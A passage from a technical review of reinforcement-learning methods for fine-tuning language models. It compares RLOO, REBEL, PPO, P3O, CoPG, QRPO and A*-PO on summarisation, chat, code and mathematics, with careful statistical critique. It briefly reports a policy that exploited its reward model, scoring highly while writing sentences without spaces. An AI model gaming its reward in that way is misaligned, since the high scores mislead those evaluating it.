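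With 64 or more responses per prompt, difference regression had lower regret for all three reward models, and the 95% confidence intervals excluded zero. With 512 responses, its regret was 9.7% lower for the Llama-based model, 13.0% lower for the Qwen3-based one and 24.0% lower for ArmoRM. Lee and colleagues conclude that the better method depends on how many scored responses each prompt has.

The k/(k − 1) factor can't explain why the advantage becomes consistent only at 64 responses, since it is already down to 1.07 at 16. A more likely explanation is that random error dominates at first for both methods because there are 3,072 weights to learn. Adding responses reduces that error but not the bias due to offsets, so the bias matters more as responses are added. The experiment doesn't test this explanation. The reward models give the same response the same score every time, so the "noise"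 here is whatever part of the reward the fixed features can't predict.

Difference regression also switched at the same point from using every pair (up to 32 responses per prompt) to using a random sample of pairs (64 and above). Sampling discards information, so this probably doesn't explain the better results.

In this experiment, the scorer only chose among stored responses. It was not used to train the model that wrote them, so it never had to score text from a policy that was learning to exploit its mistakes. The value scorer had one intercept for all prompts and could predict offsets only from its fixed features. A full reward model, which adjusts all its layers during training, may predict them much better.

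A smaller test in the paper used scorers to guide a step-by-step search for solutions to 100 competition problems. With linear scorers, the search solved 16 problems when they were trained on preference labels and 15 when they were trained by value regression. With small neural networks, it solved 13 and 10. Each method had only one search run, so these gaps are too small to be good evidence that preference labels work better.

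### Estimating the difference directly

A model can also read both responses at once and estimate the difference directly, which may be less noisy than subtracting two separate scores. Suppose a judge's strictness varies from one call to the next with a variance of 1, and its error on each response adds a variance of 0.25. If it scores two responses in separate calls, the difference has a variance of 2.5. If it scores them in the same call, the strictness cancels and the variance is 0.5. But joint scoring can introduce a bias towards whichever response comes first, so developers often run each pair in both orders.

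Xu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain*, train a pairwise reward model that takes a prompt and two responses and outputs one number, p(x,y,y′), an estimate of r(x,y) − r(x,y′). The training loss is the Bradley–Terry loss with p in place of the difference between two scores.

One reason to train on reward differences is to detect when the reward model is unsure. With ordinary reward models, one could train several and check whether they disagree, but they may disagree only because each has learned a different constant offset. Subtracting one response's reward from the other's cancels the offset, so any remaining disagreement is about how the two responses compare.

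Estimated differences are enough for RLOO, because a response's advantage is the average of its reward differences from the other responses in the group. GRPO's advantage also depends only on these differences.

However, separately estimated differences may contradict each other. If the model puts A ahead of B, B ahead of C and C ahead of A, each by one point, all three advantages are zero. Averaging removes this circular part of the differences and keeps the part that is consistent with a single score per response.

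Xu and colleagues trained a policy with RLOO on about 20,000 prompts, starting from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and sampling four responses per prompt. When the reward model was uncertain about a pair, they used DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model, to judge which response was better. They converted each judgment to a fixed large difference, positive or negative, or to zero for a tie, so the differences for these pairs did not reflect how much better one response was.

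On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, training with the pairwise reward model alone raised the win rate from 24.5% to 28.1%. The win rate reached 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the 18.3% of pairs with the highest uncertainty, which took 21,363 calls, and 28.5% when it judged a similar number of random pairs. These gaps may be partly chance, since having it judge 6.4% of pairs at random gave only 26.5%, less than using no judge. The experiment had no run with an ordinary reward model, so it shows that estimated differences are enough to train a policy but not that they work better than separate scores.

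### Judges that score one response or two

*Reasoning over mathematical objects* (Aggarwal, Ghazvininejad and colleagues, 2026) uses language models as judges that write out their reasoning before giving a score. A pointwise judge scores one response per call, while a pairwise judge compares two and scores both. With a pairwise judge, a response's reward is its average score over all its comparisons. The pairs can include every combination of responses, or one response can be picked at random as a pivot and the rest compared only with that. Both methods run each pair in both orders.

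| Responses per prompt | Pointwise calls | Pairwise calls with a pivot | Pairwise calls, all pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| 8 | 8 | 14 | 56 |
| 16 | 16 | 30 | 240 |

Scoring n responses individually takes n calls. Comparing each response with a single pivot in both orders takes 2(n − 1), and comparing all pairs in both orders takes n(n − 1). The pairwise reward model of Xu and colleagues scores all pairs in both orders, so it needs 12 calls for their four responses. Each pairwise call also includes twice as much response text. With eight responses, the pivot method takes a quarter of the calls needed for all pairs, but it bases the score of every response except the pivot on two calls instead of 14.

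Aggarwal and colleagues used pointwise judges for mathematics, where an answer is right or wrong, and pairwise judges for open-ended requests, which they consider easier to judge by comparison. For the open-ended requests, Qwen3-1.7B was both the policy and the judge. The policy's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of general instructions, was 43.9% when it wrote out its reasoning before answering and 41.4% when it didn't. With the better of two ordinary reward models, the rates were 43.0% and 37.7%, respectively.

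This lead may come from reasoning rather than pairing, because the judge reasons before scoring and ordinary reward models don't. Reasoning can give a judge an advantage without pairs. When the same small model scored mathematics responses one at a time, average accuracy over five competitions rose from 35.2% to 38.8%, compared with 36.1% with the best ordinary reward model.

Averaging a pairwise judge's scores can also give different results from averaging the score differences. Suppose the judge gives A and B scores of 8 and 7, A and C 6 and 4, and B and C 6 and 5. The differences are consistent with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, so after subtracting the group mean, A, B and C should get 1, 0 and −1. The average scores are 7, 6.5 and 4.5, which become 1, 0.5 and −1.5. B gains half a point because the judge gave higher scores overall in the call that compared it with A. Averaging the differences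 would remove this error without extra judge calls.

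## Which works better on summarisation?

On TL;DR, methods that train on reward differences have matched or beaten PPO, with leads in win rate ranging from half a point for REBEL to 10 points for RLOO. But PPO also differs from these methods in its clipping, value network and token-level credit, and the studies rarely isolate any one of these. The best evidence that training on reward differences itself helps is a gain of 3.5 points in one study, and that could be partly luck.

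Most of the numbers come from five studies.

| Main method | Policy | Reward model | Measure | Posts in the evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO | Pythia 6.9B | Starts from the same fine-tuned model | GPT-4 win rate over human summaries | 1,000 |
| REBEL | Pythia 1.4B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Same size as the policy | GPT-4 win rate over human summaries | 600 |
| PPO (replication) | Pythia 1B, 2.8B and 6.9B | Same size as the policy | GPT-3.5 win rate over human summaries | Validation posts |
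| P3O | A 6B model | GPT-J 6B | Reward score against KL divergence | 200 |
| CoPG | Llama 2 7B | Trained on TL;DR comparisons | Reward score | 1,024 |

### What a second response adds

Ahmadian and colleagues came closest to changing only the baseline. They trained Pythia 6.9B by several methods, each time starting from the same fine-tuned model and using the same reward model. GPT-4 then compared each method's summaries of 1,000 test posts with the human-written ones.

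| Method | Win rate | Main change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6% | – |
| Policy gradient with a value network | 70.4% | No clipping, and every token gets the full observed reward |
| REINFORCE | 70.7% | The whole summary is one action, and a moving average replaces the value network |
| RLOO, two responses per post | 74.2% | The other response's reward is the baseline |
| RLOO, four responses per post | 77.9% | The average of three other rewards is the baseline |

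The most informative comparison is between REINFORCE and two-response RLOO. Neither uses a value network or clipping, and both treat the whole summary as one action. The main difference is that RLOO's baseline removes prompt-level offsets, while REINFORCE's moving average doesn't. RLOO's win rate was 3.5 points higher. With 1,000 posts, each win rate has a standard error of about 1.4 points, so the gap has a margin of error of up to 4 points, though probably less because GPT-4 judged both methods on the same posts.

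RLOO also trained on more summaries. With the same number of training steps, the two-response run generated twice as many as REINFORCE, and the four-response run generated four times as many. This may matter less than it seems for the two-response run because, at a fixed number of posts, two responses that serve as each other's baselines give a gradient about as noisy as one response with an exact baseline. The 3.5 points are therefore a rough estimate of what REINFORCE would gain from a perfect baseline for each post. In the four-response run, the noise within each post is only a third as large, so the extra sampling probably contributed more to its further 3.7 points.

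Extra summaries don't fully explain RLOO's advantage, because RAFT, another method in the study, samples the same number. RAFT keeps the summary with the highest reward and fine-tunes the model to imitate it. It reached 72.1% with two summaries per post and 73.2% with four, 2.1 and 4.7 points below RLOO. RAFT's choice depends only on the ranking within a post, so prompt-level offsets can't hurt it. But it doesn't use the worse summaries or how much worse they are.

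One result in the table doesn't fit the case for differences very well. A value network can also learn the offsets, yet the policy gradient with a value network did no better than REINFORCE. The network may have predicted the offsets badly, or the offsets may have been too small to matter and RLOO gained mainly from its additional samples. The study doesn't show which explanation is right.

### Fitting the difference against PPO

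Gao and colleagues compared REBEL with their own PPO runs at two model sizes. They trained low-rank adapters, which are small additions to a model whose original weights stay fixed, and averaged the results over three random seeds. A June 2023 version of GPT-4 judged the summaries, and each win rate came from a random sample of 600 test posts. Before this training, the fine-tuned models had win rates of 24.9% and 28.2%.

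The last column of the table shows the reward score minus the KL penalty. The penalty has a weight of 0.05, the value all three methods used in training.

| Size | Method | Win rate | Reward score | KL from the fine-tuned model | Score minus 0.05 × KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.4B | PPO | 51.7% | 1.74 | 29.3 | 0.28 |
| 1.4B | REBEL | 55.1% | 1.84 | 32.6 | 0.21 |
| 1.4B | Iterative DPO | 47.2% | 1.73 | 29.7 | 0.25 |
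| 2.8B | PPO | 67.4% | 2.37 | 27.2 | 1.01 |
| 2.8B | REBEL | 70.2% | 2.44 | 29.0 | 0.99 |
| 2.8B | Iterative DPO | 63.1% | 2.37 | 28.1 | 0.97 |

REBEL's win rate was 3.4 points higher than PPO's at the smaller model size and 2.8 points higher at the larger one. Win rates varied between seeds with a standard deviation of 1.3 to 1.4 points, so each lead has a standard error of about 1.1 points. This is fairly good evidence of a real difference between these particular runs, though there were only three seeds.

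PPO is level with REBEL or slightly ahead on the objective that the methods were trained to maximise, shown in the last column. REBEL earned more reward by moving further from the fine-tuned model, but the penalty for doing so cancels the gain, so its higher reward is not evidence that it optimises better.

The extra movement may also explain part of the lead in win rate. In REBEL's runs with different values of η, the win rate rose steadily with the KL divergence. Interpolating between the two runs with the highest KL gives REBEL a win rate of about 69% at PPO's KL of 27.2, which would reduce its lead from 2.8 points to 1.7. This adjustment is crude because η changes other things as well.

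Tuning could also account for REBEL's 3-point lead over PPO. In those runs, REBEL beat PPO at only one of the four values of η, and the main results use that value. PPO had no similar search and ran with the settings from *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, which deliberately did no learning-rate search.

PPO and iterative DPO do equally well on the training objective, with almost identical reward scores and KL divergences. But PPO's win rate is more than 4 points higher at each model size, so the win rates also reflect something that neither measure captures. Summary length is one possible explanation, because the win rates aren't corrected for it. In the PPO replication, dividing the rewards by their standard deviation made the summaries shorter and weakened GPT's preference for them. REBEL's lead over PPO is smaller than this unexplained gap between PPO and iterative DPO.

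Iterative DPO is the method in the table most similar to REBEL. It also draws pairs from the current policy and has no value network, but it uses only the order of the two rewards. REBEL's lead of 7.9 and 7.1 points over it is therefore evidence about using the size of the reward gap, not about using pairs instead of single responses. This baseline may be flawed, or its loss may only be misprinted. The printed loss multiplies the logarithm by the sign of the reward gap, whereas DPO would put the sign inside the logarithm. When the second summary is better, the gradient of the printed loss grows as the policy separates the two summaries, and the loss never levels off.

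Gao and colleagues timed the 2.8-billion-parameter model over 100 batches of 512 prompts. REBEL was faster and needed less memory than both PPO and four-response RLOO. PPO also has to update a value network, and four-response RLOO has to generate twice as many summaries as REBEL. Two-response RLOO took about as much time and memory as REBEL, so the savings over PPO come from dropping the value network and don't depend on the regression.

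### The top three at 6.9 billion parameters

For the largest model, Gao and colleagues report win rates of 78.1% for REBEL, 77.9% for four-response RLOO, 77.6% for PPO and 74.2% for two-response RLOO. They trained only REBEL and a DPO baseline themselves. They took the RLOO figures from Ahmadian and colleagues, and the PPO figure from the replication.

The first three numbers are too close to rank. A win rate of 78% on 600 posts has a standard error of

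√(0.78 × 0.22 / 600) ≈ 0.017

or 1.7 points, which means a margin of error of about 3.3 points either way. The standard deviation between REBEL's seeds was also 1.7 points, so the seeds varied about as much as one would expect from the choice of posts alone. If each seed had a fresh sample of posts, the standard error of the average would drop to 1 point, still twice REBEL's lead over PPO. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of half a point, one would need more than 100,000 posts for each method. The TL;DR test set has about 6,550.

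Larger samples wouldn't make these numbers comparable, because the three studies trained and judged their models differently. The RLOO study told its judge that a good summary is "both precise and concise", while REBEL's judge was told to consider accuracy, coverage and coherence, which could favour longer summaries. The main results in *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* use GPT-3.5 as the judge and posts from the validation set, and the best 6.9-billion-parameter model won nearly 80% of the time. If the 77.6% comes from that evaluation, both the judge and the posts differ from REBEL's.

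Such details can matter a lot even between two PPO runs. Ahmadian and colleagues' PPO run had a win rate of 67.6%, 10 points below the PPO figure in REBEL's table, although both runs trained Pythia 6.9B on TL;DR. The figure in REBEL's table comes from a replication that trained on a million summaries, at least three times as many as Ahmadian and colleagues' run, with a higher learning rate and a stronger KL penalty. REBEL leads PPO by 0.5 points or 10.5, depending on which run it is compared with.

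The amount of training behind REBEL's own figure is also uncertain. Its settings list one pass through the 117,000 training posts, but the plots for the 2.8-billion-parameter model cover 2,000 batches of 512, enough for almost nine passes.

The 3.9-point gap between REBEL and two-response RLOO is more interesting, because both methods use the difference between two rewards and need similar amounts of compute. A real gap would suggest that fitting the difference works better than using it as a gradient weight. But these two results also come from different studies, and the gap is small compared with the 10 points between the two PPO runs.

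### Reward gained per unit of KL

A single win rate depends on when training stopped, so Wu and colleagues evaluate each model every 500 gradient steps. They plot its reward score against its KL divergence from the fine-tuned model, which gives a curve called a frontier. One method is better than another if it has a higher reward at the same KL.

Wu and colleagues compared P3O, PPO and online DPO on TL;DR, starting each from the same 6B model and averaging results over 200 test posts. P3O with joint clipping reached almost the highest reward of any method and had the best trade-off between reward and KL divergence. Online DPO learned faster, but its KL divergence was 25% higher than P3O's at the same reward. P3O with separate clipping reached a slightly higher reward than with joint clipping, but Wu and colleagues left it out of their plot.

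The comparison was fair to PPO because Wu and colleagues tried five learning rates, chose the one that gave PPO its best frontier, and used it for the other methods too. P3O still outperformed PPO, with half as many posts.

The result still doesn't isolate the effect of using reward differences, since P3O also drops the value network and applies clipping to whole responses instead of individual tokens. If Wu and colleagues kept the reward normalisation from trlX's TL;DR example, PPO's rewards had no prompt-level offsets, so P3O's advantage must come from something other than removing them.

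The bigger limitation is that the scores came from the same reward model used for training, and models can score well on it with bad summaries. In *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO*, two runs with a 1-billion-parameter model reached KL divergences of about 50 and 85. They scored better than the other runs even after the KL penalty was subtracted, but GPT preferred their summaries to the human ones less than 20% of the time. One of these models had learned to write whole sentences without spaces between words.

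REBEL's experiments show a milder case. At 2.8 billion parameters, ordinary DPO, which Gao and colleagues trained on the fixed set of human comparisons, had a reward score of 2.40, slightly above PPO's 2.37. But its KL divergence was 64.3, more than twice PPO's, and its win rate was almost 14 points lower. Low KL at a given reward therefore has some value, and P3O's frontier counts in its favour. However, Wu and colleagues had GPT-4 judge only their dialogue models, so their TL;DR result has no independent check.

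A reward model's agreement with the judge also depends on its size. In the PPO replication, the reward models with 6.9 and 2.8 billion parameters agreed with GPT-3.5 on 77% and 73% of pairs. The one with 1 billion agreed on only about 40%, which is worse than chance. REBEL's smallest comparison used a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters. If that model also agreed poorly with the judge, the win rates at that size partly measure how the policies responded to a poor reward.

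### Training on stored summaries

Flet-Berliac and colleagues tested CoPG on a fixed dataset, with no new summaries generated during training. They fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on the human summaries and trained a reward model on the TL;DR comparisons. The reward model agreed with the human labels on 72.8% of validation pairs. They treated its scores as correct because they were testing whether CoPG can maximise a given reward, not whether the reward is good.

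The policy trained for two passes on the stored pairs from the comparison dataset. CoPG used the reward model's scores for both summaries in each pair. For the rival methods, DPO and IPO, Flet-Berliac and colleagues replaced the human labels with the reward model's ranking of the two summaries, so all three methods learned from the same reward model.

They tried six values of β for each method and kept the one with the highest final reward: 0.06 for CoPG, 0.1 for DPO and 0.01 for IPO. With these settings, CoPG reached the highest reward on 1,024 validation posts, followed by IPO and then DPO, and it got there faster than either.

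CoPG worked well for β between 0.03 and 0.1. Below that, training became unstable and the reward of new summaries dropped, but this didn't show up in the validation loss. Even a method that trains on stored text therefore needs regular samples from the policy to check whether training is working. DPO was about as sensitive to β as CoPG, and IPO seemed more stable over the values tested.

All three methods in this experiment train on pairs, so it provides no evidence on whether reward differences work better than absolute reward. It compares using the size of the reward gap with using only its sign. Flet-Berliac and colleagues compared CoPG with ordinary policy gradients in their bandit problem, where the answer is easy to calculate, but not on TL;DR. A fair comparison would include a method such as DRO, which can learn from the same stored summaries one at a time. The TL;DR runs also have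 no independent judge, and the plot of reward against KL covers only dialogue.

Bartoldson and colleagues' 2025 test of stale data on TL;DR also doesn't compare reward differences with absolute reward, because its loss centres the reward within each group in every run.

### An experiment that would isolate the difference

None of these five studies compares paired and single-response training with everything else equal. The comparison would be fairly easy to run. Lambert points out that RLOO's advantage estimate can be used with PPO's clipping, so a study could change the baseline and keep the clipping the same.

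All runs would start from the same fine-tuned model, with the same reward model and the same total number of summaries.

| Run | Summaries per post | How the reward enters training |
|---|---|---|
| Learned baseline, many posts | 1 | Gradient weight: reward minus the value network's prediction |
| Learned baseline, paired sampling | 2 | Gradient weight: reward minus the value network's prediction |
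| Partner as baseline | 2 | Gradient weight: reward minus the other summary's reward |
| Absolute regression | 2 | Target for each log-ratio, with a learned value for the post |
| Difference regression | 2 | Target for the difference between two log-ratios |

The two runs that use a gradient weight and two summaries per post would differ only in the baseline. If the value network is accurate, the run that uses it should do slightly better, because the reward of a single paired summary is a noisy baseline. If that run does worse, the network has failed to learn the offsets quickly enough. Comparing the two regressions would test the same thing for policy fitting. The run with one summary per post is included because a developer who doesn't need pairs would use the same budget to cover twice as many posts.

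One could also test the theory about offsets by choosing a random constant for each post, adding it to all of that post's rewards, and repeating the runs. With the same random seeds, the runs that subtract a partner's reward should not change, provided that the penalty for overlong summaries gets the same constant. Any drop in performance in the other runs would measure the harm from offsets. This would complement Shen and colleagues' test of contrastive rewards, which removed offsets from PPO's reward instead of adding them.

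The evaluation would need several seeds, a correction for length, a comparison at equal KL and more posts than these studies used. Near a win rate of 70%, an 80% chance of detecting a 3-point difference requires about 3,700 posts per method, or fewer if both methods summarise the same posts. The TL;DR test set is large enough for that.

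## Which works better on chat, code and mathematics?

On chat, training on reward differences has done better than training on absolute reward when the responses were newly generated, but worse when they were stored. On mathematics, the two reach about the same accuracy, but training on absolute reward takes less time. Each of these comparisons also changes something besides the use of pairs, and two paired methods can differ as much as a paired method and an absolute one.

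| Methods | Task | Source of the reward | Training responses | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P3O and PPO | Chat | Reward model | Fresh | P3O |
| REBEL and APA | Chat | Reward model | Fresh | REBEL on two of three chat measures |
| QRPO and REBEL | Chat | Reward model | Stored | QRPO |
| QRPO and REBEL | Code | Share of tests passed | Stored | QRPO |
| A*-PO and REBEL | Mathematics | Right or wrong | Fresh | Level in accuracy, A*-PO faster |

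### Chat with fresh responses

Wu and colleagues trained Pythia models with 1 and 6 billion parameters on Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dialogues, using a reward model with 6 billion parameters. As on TL;DR, they compared rewards at equal KL, this time on 280 test prompts. At both sizes, P3O with separate clipping scored higher than PPO, and P3O with joint clipping scored higher than online DPO, in each case by 0.1 to 0.3 points of reward.

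Unlike those on TL;DR, these experiments also used an independent judge, GPT-4. It judged the answers of P3O with joint clipping better than PPO's in 57.0% of comparisons, and better than those of the fine-tuned starting model in 69.3%. Online DPO won only 45.4% of its comparisons with P3O, although the reward model scored the two almost equally. Online DPO had moved much further from the starting model.

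P3O also had a higher KL than PPO in this test, because Wu and colleagues picked each method's checkpoint with the highest reward instead of matching KL. If GPT-4 judged 280 prompts, the margin of error on the 57.0% would be about 6 points either way. The result agrees with Shen and colleagues' experiment on Anthropic's dialogues, where subtracting stored scores from PPO's reward, with no pairs in the update, produced a lead of similar size.

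REBEL and APA are more similar to each other than P3O and PPO are, since both fit log-ratios by regression, REBEL to reward differences and APA to each token's advantage. Gao and colleagues used the same base model (OpenChat-3.5), reward model and prompts as had been used for APA. They compared the results on MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions whose answers GPT-4 scores out of 10, and on AlpacaEval 2.0, which measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4 Turbo's on 805 questions. The length-controlled version of AlpacaEval estimates what the win rate would be if the answers were equally long.

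| Measure | Before training | APA | REBEL |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 7.69 | 7.43 | 8.06 |
| AlpacaEval, length-controlled | 12.2% | 14.7% | 17.3% |
| AlpacaEval, uncorrected | 11.7% | 14.2% | 12.8% |

The uncorrected win rates have a standard error of about 1.2 points each, so APA's lead on that measure could easily be due to chance. On six tests of knowledge and reasoning, the two models scored within a point of each other.

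Gao and colleagues evaluated Starling-LM-7B-alpha, which APA's developers had already released, instead of training an APA model themselves, so the two runs may differ in tuning and amount of training. The APA model also scored lower on MT-Bench than the model it started from. That could reflect a poor training run or a poor match to this evaluation as easily as a weakness of absolute reward.

### QRPO against paired methods on stored responses

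In the most direct test, Matrenok and colleagues (2025) compared QRPO with REBEL, DPO and SimPO. SimPO is a relative of DPO that uses the average log-probability per token instead of the log-ratio. They trained 225 models with each method, 216 for chat and 9 for code. The chat runs covered two starting models (Llama 8B and Mistral 7B), two datasets, six ways of preparing the training responses, three learning rates and three values of β.

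Matrenok and colleagues trained models with REBEL and QRPO on scores from ArmoRM, a public reward model. They trained models with DPO and SimPO on rankings, which came from the same scores in most settings. All four methods used the same amount of text, because QRPO also used both responses in every pair, although it applied its loss to each one separately. The researchers chose the best model for each method on one set of prompts and tested it on another.

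The table gives length-controlled AlpacaEval win rates in percent, with uncorrected win rates in brackets.

| Starting model and dataset | DPO | SimPO | REBEL | QRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, Magpie-Air | 47.7 (53.7) | 49.2 (49.6) | 46.3 (45.5) | 50.6 (56.5) |
| Llama, UltraFeedback | 39.4 (34.3) | 47.0 (39.2) | 39.5 (37.8) | 49.8 (65.6) |
| Mistral, Magpie-Air | 42.1 (49.8) | 44.0 (49.9) | 40.7 (46.5) | 44.4 (46.6) |
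| Mistral, UltraFeedback | 38.8 (39.0) | 38.8 (34.8) | 31.5 (35.5) | 38.8 (36.7) |

With Llama, QRPO led REBEL by 4.3 and 10.3 points on the length-controlled measure. With Mistral, it led REBEL by 3.7 and 7.3 points, but it led the best paired method by 0.4 points on one dataset and did not lead it on the other. Without the length correction, QRPO and REBEL scored nearly the same with Mistral. The uncorrected win rates have standard errors of up to 1.8 points. Matrenok and colleagues trained each configuration only once, so no error bar accounts for differences between training runs.

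The reward scores are weaker evidence for absolute reward than the win rates are. QRPO's gain in average ArmoRM score over the starting model was 8% to 11% larger than REBEL's in all four rows, before any correction for length. But REBEL had the lowest score of the four methods every time, sometimes by a tiny margin, while SimPO had the highest with Llama and DPO had the highest with Mistral. Since DPO and SimPO also use pairs, they should have fallen behind QRPO too if pairing were the main handicap. Some of REBEL's deficit therefore probably comes from its loss or its tuning.

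The search tried the same number of settings for each method, but its choice of values may have suited QRPO better. QRPO's three values of β were 0.0003, 0.001 and 0.003, a range that Matrenok and colleagues had found to work in preliminary experiments. REBEL's values, taken from Gao and colleagues' chat experiments, were 0.000001, 0.0001 and 0.01. These are 100 times apart, so a good value could lie between two of them.

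### Where the training responses came from

Magpie-Air's answers come from Llama 3 8B Instruct, which is stronger than either starting model. In some runs, Matrenok and colleagues instead generated six answers with the model they were about to train and kept either the best and worst or a random pair. In half of the runs, they first fine-tuned the model on the dataset's preferred answers. The table shows the average ArmoRM score of the best Llama model in each setting, without length correction.

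| Training responses | REBEL | QRPO | REBEL after fine-tuning | QRPO after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset (stronger model) | 0.1861 | 0.1879 | 0.1937 | 0.1972 |
| Best and worst of six own answers | 0.1813 | 0.1788 | 0.1884 | 0.1851 |
| Random pair of own answers | 0.1776 | 0.1804 | 0.1859 | 0.1790 |

QRPO did better on the stronger model's answers, and REBEL did better on the best and worst of the model's own answers. On the random pairs, each method won once. QRPO's last score is hard to interpret because correcting it for length raises it to 0.1994.

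One reason for this pattern is that QRPO had only one stored reference score per prompt on Magpie-Air, so each quantile reward was 0 or 1. In a separate experiment with the model's own answers, QRPO improved steadily with more stored scores. With the stronger model's answers, one to three scores were nearly enough. More stored scores might therefore have closed the gap in the second row.

The single score also means that QRPO's best Llama model on Magpie-Air learned nothing about how large each reward was. That model used β = 0.0003, which sets the zero point of the update at 0.9976. At the start of training, an answer that lost to the reference got a weight of −0.9976, and one that matched or beat it got +0.0024. QRPO therefore worked almost entirely by lowering the probability of losing answers.

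This behaviour fits part of Matrenok and colleagues' argument about two good responses. REBEL lowers the probability of the worse one, while QRPO, with these settings, lowers neither response's probability. But the behaviour doesn't support the idea that absolute reward helps because it contains more information, since QRPO had discarded that information before training. REBEL's best model on the same data used β = 0.000001, which is far too small for the policy to reach the regression targets. The experiment is therefore more a comparison of two ways of weighting updates than of two fitted regressions.

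### Effects of the fixed reference and the quantile reward

Matrenok and colleagues used only REBEL's first round, keeping the starting model as the reference and never sampling new responses during training. This could matter because, as Huang and colleagues show, a fixed reference requires a weak KL penalty for the policy to improve much, and a weak penalty also lets the policy lose good responses. If the reference moves with the policy, the penalty can be strong in each round and the policy can still change a lot over many rounds.

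The missing rounds may not have lowered REBEL's chat scores much. Gao and colleagues ran three rounds from Llama 3 8B Instruct, with ArmoRM and UltraFeedback prompts. The length-controlled AlpacaEval win rate was 48.3% after one round, 50.0% after two and 49.7% after three. On Arena-Hard, the win rate fell from 34.5% to 30.4% and then 30.0%. They suspect overfitting to the training prompts. The 1.7-point AlpacaEval gain from the second round would not have closed either gap with Llama in the QRPO comparison, though that comparison started from a different model.

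The quantile transform is the harder problem, because the methods then differ in their reward as well as their objective. The transform limits the influence of extreme scores and puts all prompts on the same scale, and either effect could also help a paired method. Training REBEL on differences between quantile rewards would separate the effect of the transform from the effect of using pairs instead of single responses, but the comparison doesn't include this run.

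### Code

For the code experiment, Matrenok and colleagues trained the Llama model on 2,641 LeetCode programming problems. The reward was the share of a problem's tests, typically about 100, that a solution passed. Before training, the model wrote 20 solutions to each problem, which formed ten random pairs. QRPO used 20 stored scores to compute its quantiles.

| Method | Average share of tests passed |
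|---|---|
| Before training | 20.9% |
| SimPO | 22.3% |
| REBEL | 26.1% |
| DPO | 30.2% |
| QRPO | 32.7% |

REBEL trains on the exact difference in pass rates, yet it did worse here than DPO, which uses only their order. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that QRPO suits this task because the baselines lose the absolute signal when they turn rewards into preferences. That loss can't explain why REBEL did worse than DPO, because REBEL doesn't turn rewards into preferences. The coarse grid for β might explain it, since the values tried for REBEL were 0.0001, 0.01 and 1.

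QRPO leads DPO by 2.5 points, but the final test had only about 114 problems. The choice of problems alone could give each pass rate a standard error of up to 4 points. The comparison is more precise than this suggests because all methods were tested on the same problems, but a lead of this size is still weak evidence.

Pass rates also suit the quantile method less well than reward-model scores do, because failed solutions often tie at zero. If all 20 stored solutions to a problem fail every test, another complete failure ties with them and gets the top quantile reward of 1, so QRPO would make it slightly more likely. In REBEL, the reward difference between two such failures is zero, so the pair would cause no update at the start of training.

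### Mathematics with one response or two

On mathematics, the closest comparison is between REBEL, which uses two fresh solutions to each problem, and A*-PO, which uses one fresh solution and eight stored ones. Brantley and colleagues used both methods, along with PPO and GRPO, to train Qwen2.5 models of three sizes on 7,500 problems from MATH.

The accuracies below are averages over the MATH500, Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AMC 2023 benchmarks. Time, peak memory use and KL divergence are for the largest model.

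| Method | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Hours | Memory | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 25.2% | 31.9% | 38.9% | – | – | – |
| PPO | 32.4% | 37.8% | 48.7% | 20.5 | 93% | 0.133 |
| GRPO | 33.5% | 38.6% | 49.1% | 20.2 | 78% | 0.172 |
| REBEL | 33.2% | 39.8% | 50.2% | 14.7 | 99% | 0.124 |
| A*-PO | 33.6% | 38.9% | 50.3% | 11.0 | 77% | 0.078 |

REBEL averaged 41.1% over the three sizes and A*-PO averaged 40.9%, so there is no sign that either kind of reward leads to better accuracy. GRPO averaged 40.4%, but it used only two responses per problem, and a larger group might have made up the difference. On GSM8K, all four methods also reached similar accuracy.

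The differences in training time and memory use are much clearer. A*-PO took 25% to 33% less time than REBEL at each size, including the time to generate the eight stored solutions. Those solutions need no training step, so a fast text-generation system can produce them in parallel. REBEL needs more memory because it processes both solutions of a pair in the same update.

A*-PO also stayed closest to the starting model at every size. Brantley and colleagues attribute this to its fixed reference policy, so absolute reward may not be the cause.

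Memory matters more for long solutions. In another experiment, REBEL ran out of memory when training a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 on 5,000 problems with up to 16,384 tokens of context. Before training, the model solved 15.2% of problems per attempt, averaged over four competitions. It solved 21.6% after training with A*-PO, 21.5% with PPO and 21.0% with GRPO. Training took 49 hours with A*-PO, 88 with PPO and 90 with GRPO. The PPO-trained model solved the most problems at least once in 32 attempts, 55.0%, compared with 50.8% for A*-PO.

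Brantley and colleagues also used the stored solutions to filter the training problems. Dropping every problem on which all eight stored solutions were wrong shortened training by 28% and slightly improved accuracy on MATH500. The results in the table don't include this filter. A paired method could use the same filter, but it would have to generate the extra solutions first.

### A contrastive loss for right and wrong answers

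Much of the recent work on mathematics compares one relative method with another. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards from a Contrastive Perspective* (2026) introduces ConSPO, which contrasts each right answer with all the wrong answers in its group. Let s be an answer's average log-probability per token. For a right answer with score s⁺, ConSPO minimises

−τ log [ exp((s⁺ − m)/τ) / ( exp((s⁺ − m)/τ) + Σ exp(s⁻/τ) ) ]

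The sum runs over the wrong answers. The temperature τ controls how strongly the loss concentrates on high-scoring wrong answers, and the margin m grows early in training. With one right and one wrong answer, this is essentially SimPO's loss applied to fresh samples.

GRPO gives all correct answers in a group the same weight, whatever probability the policy assigns to them. ConSPO is meant to make larger updates when a correct answer is barely more probable than the wrong ones. The table gives average accuracy over seven mathematics benchmarks, or four for Llama 3.2 3B. The other methods compared are variants of GRPO and related group methods.

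| Model | Before training | GRPO | Best other rival | ConSPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 33.5% | 40.0% | 42.8% | 44.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 7B | 47.7% | 55.1% | 55.4% | 57.5% |
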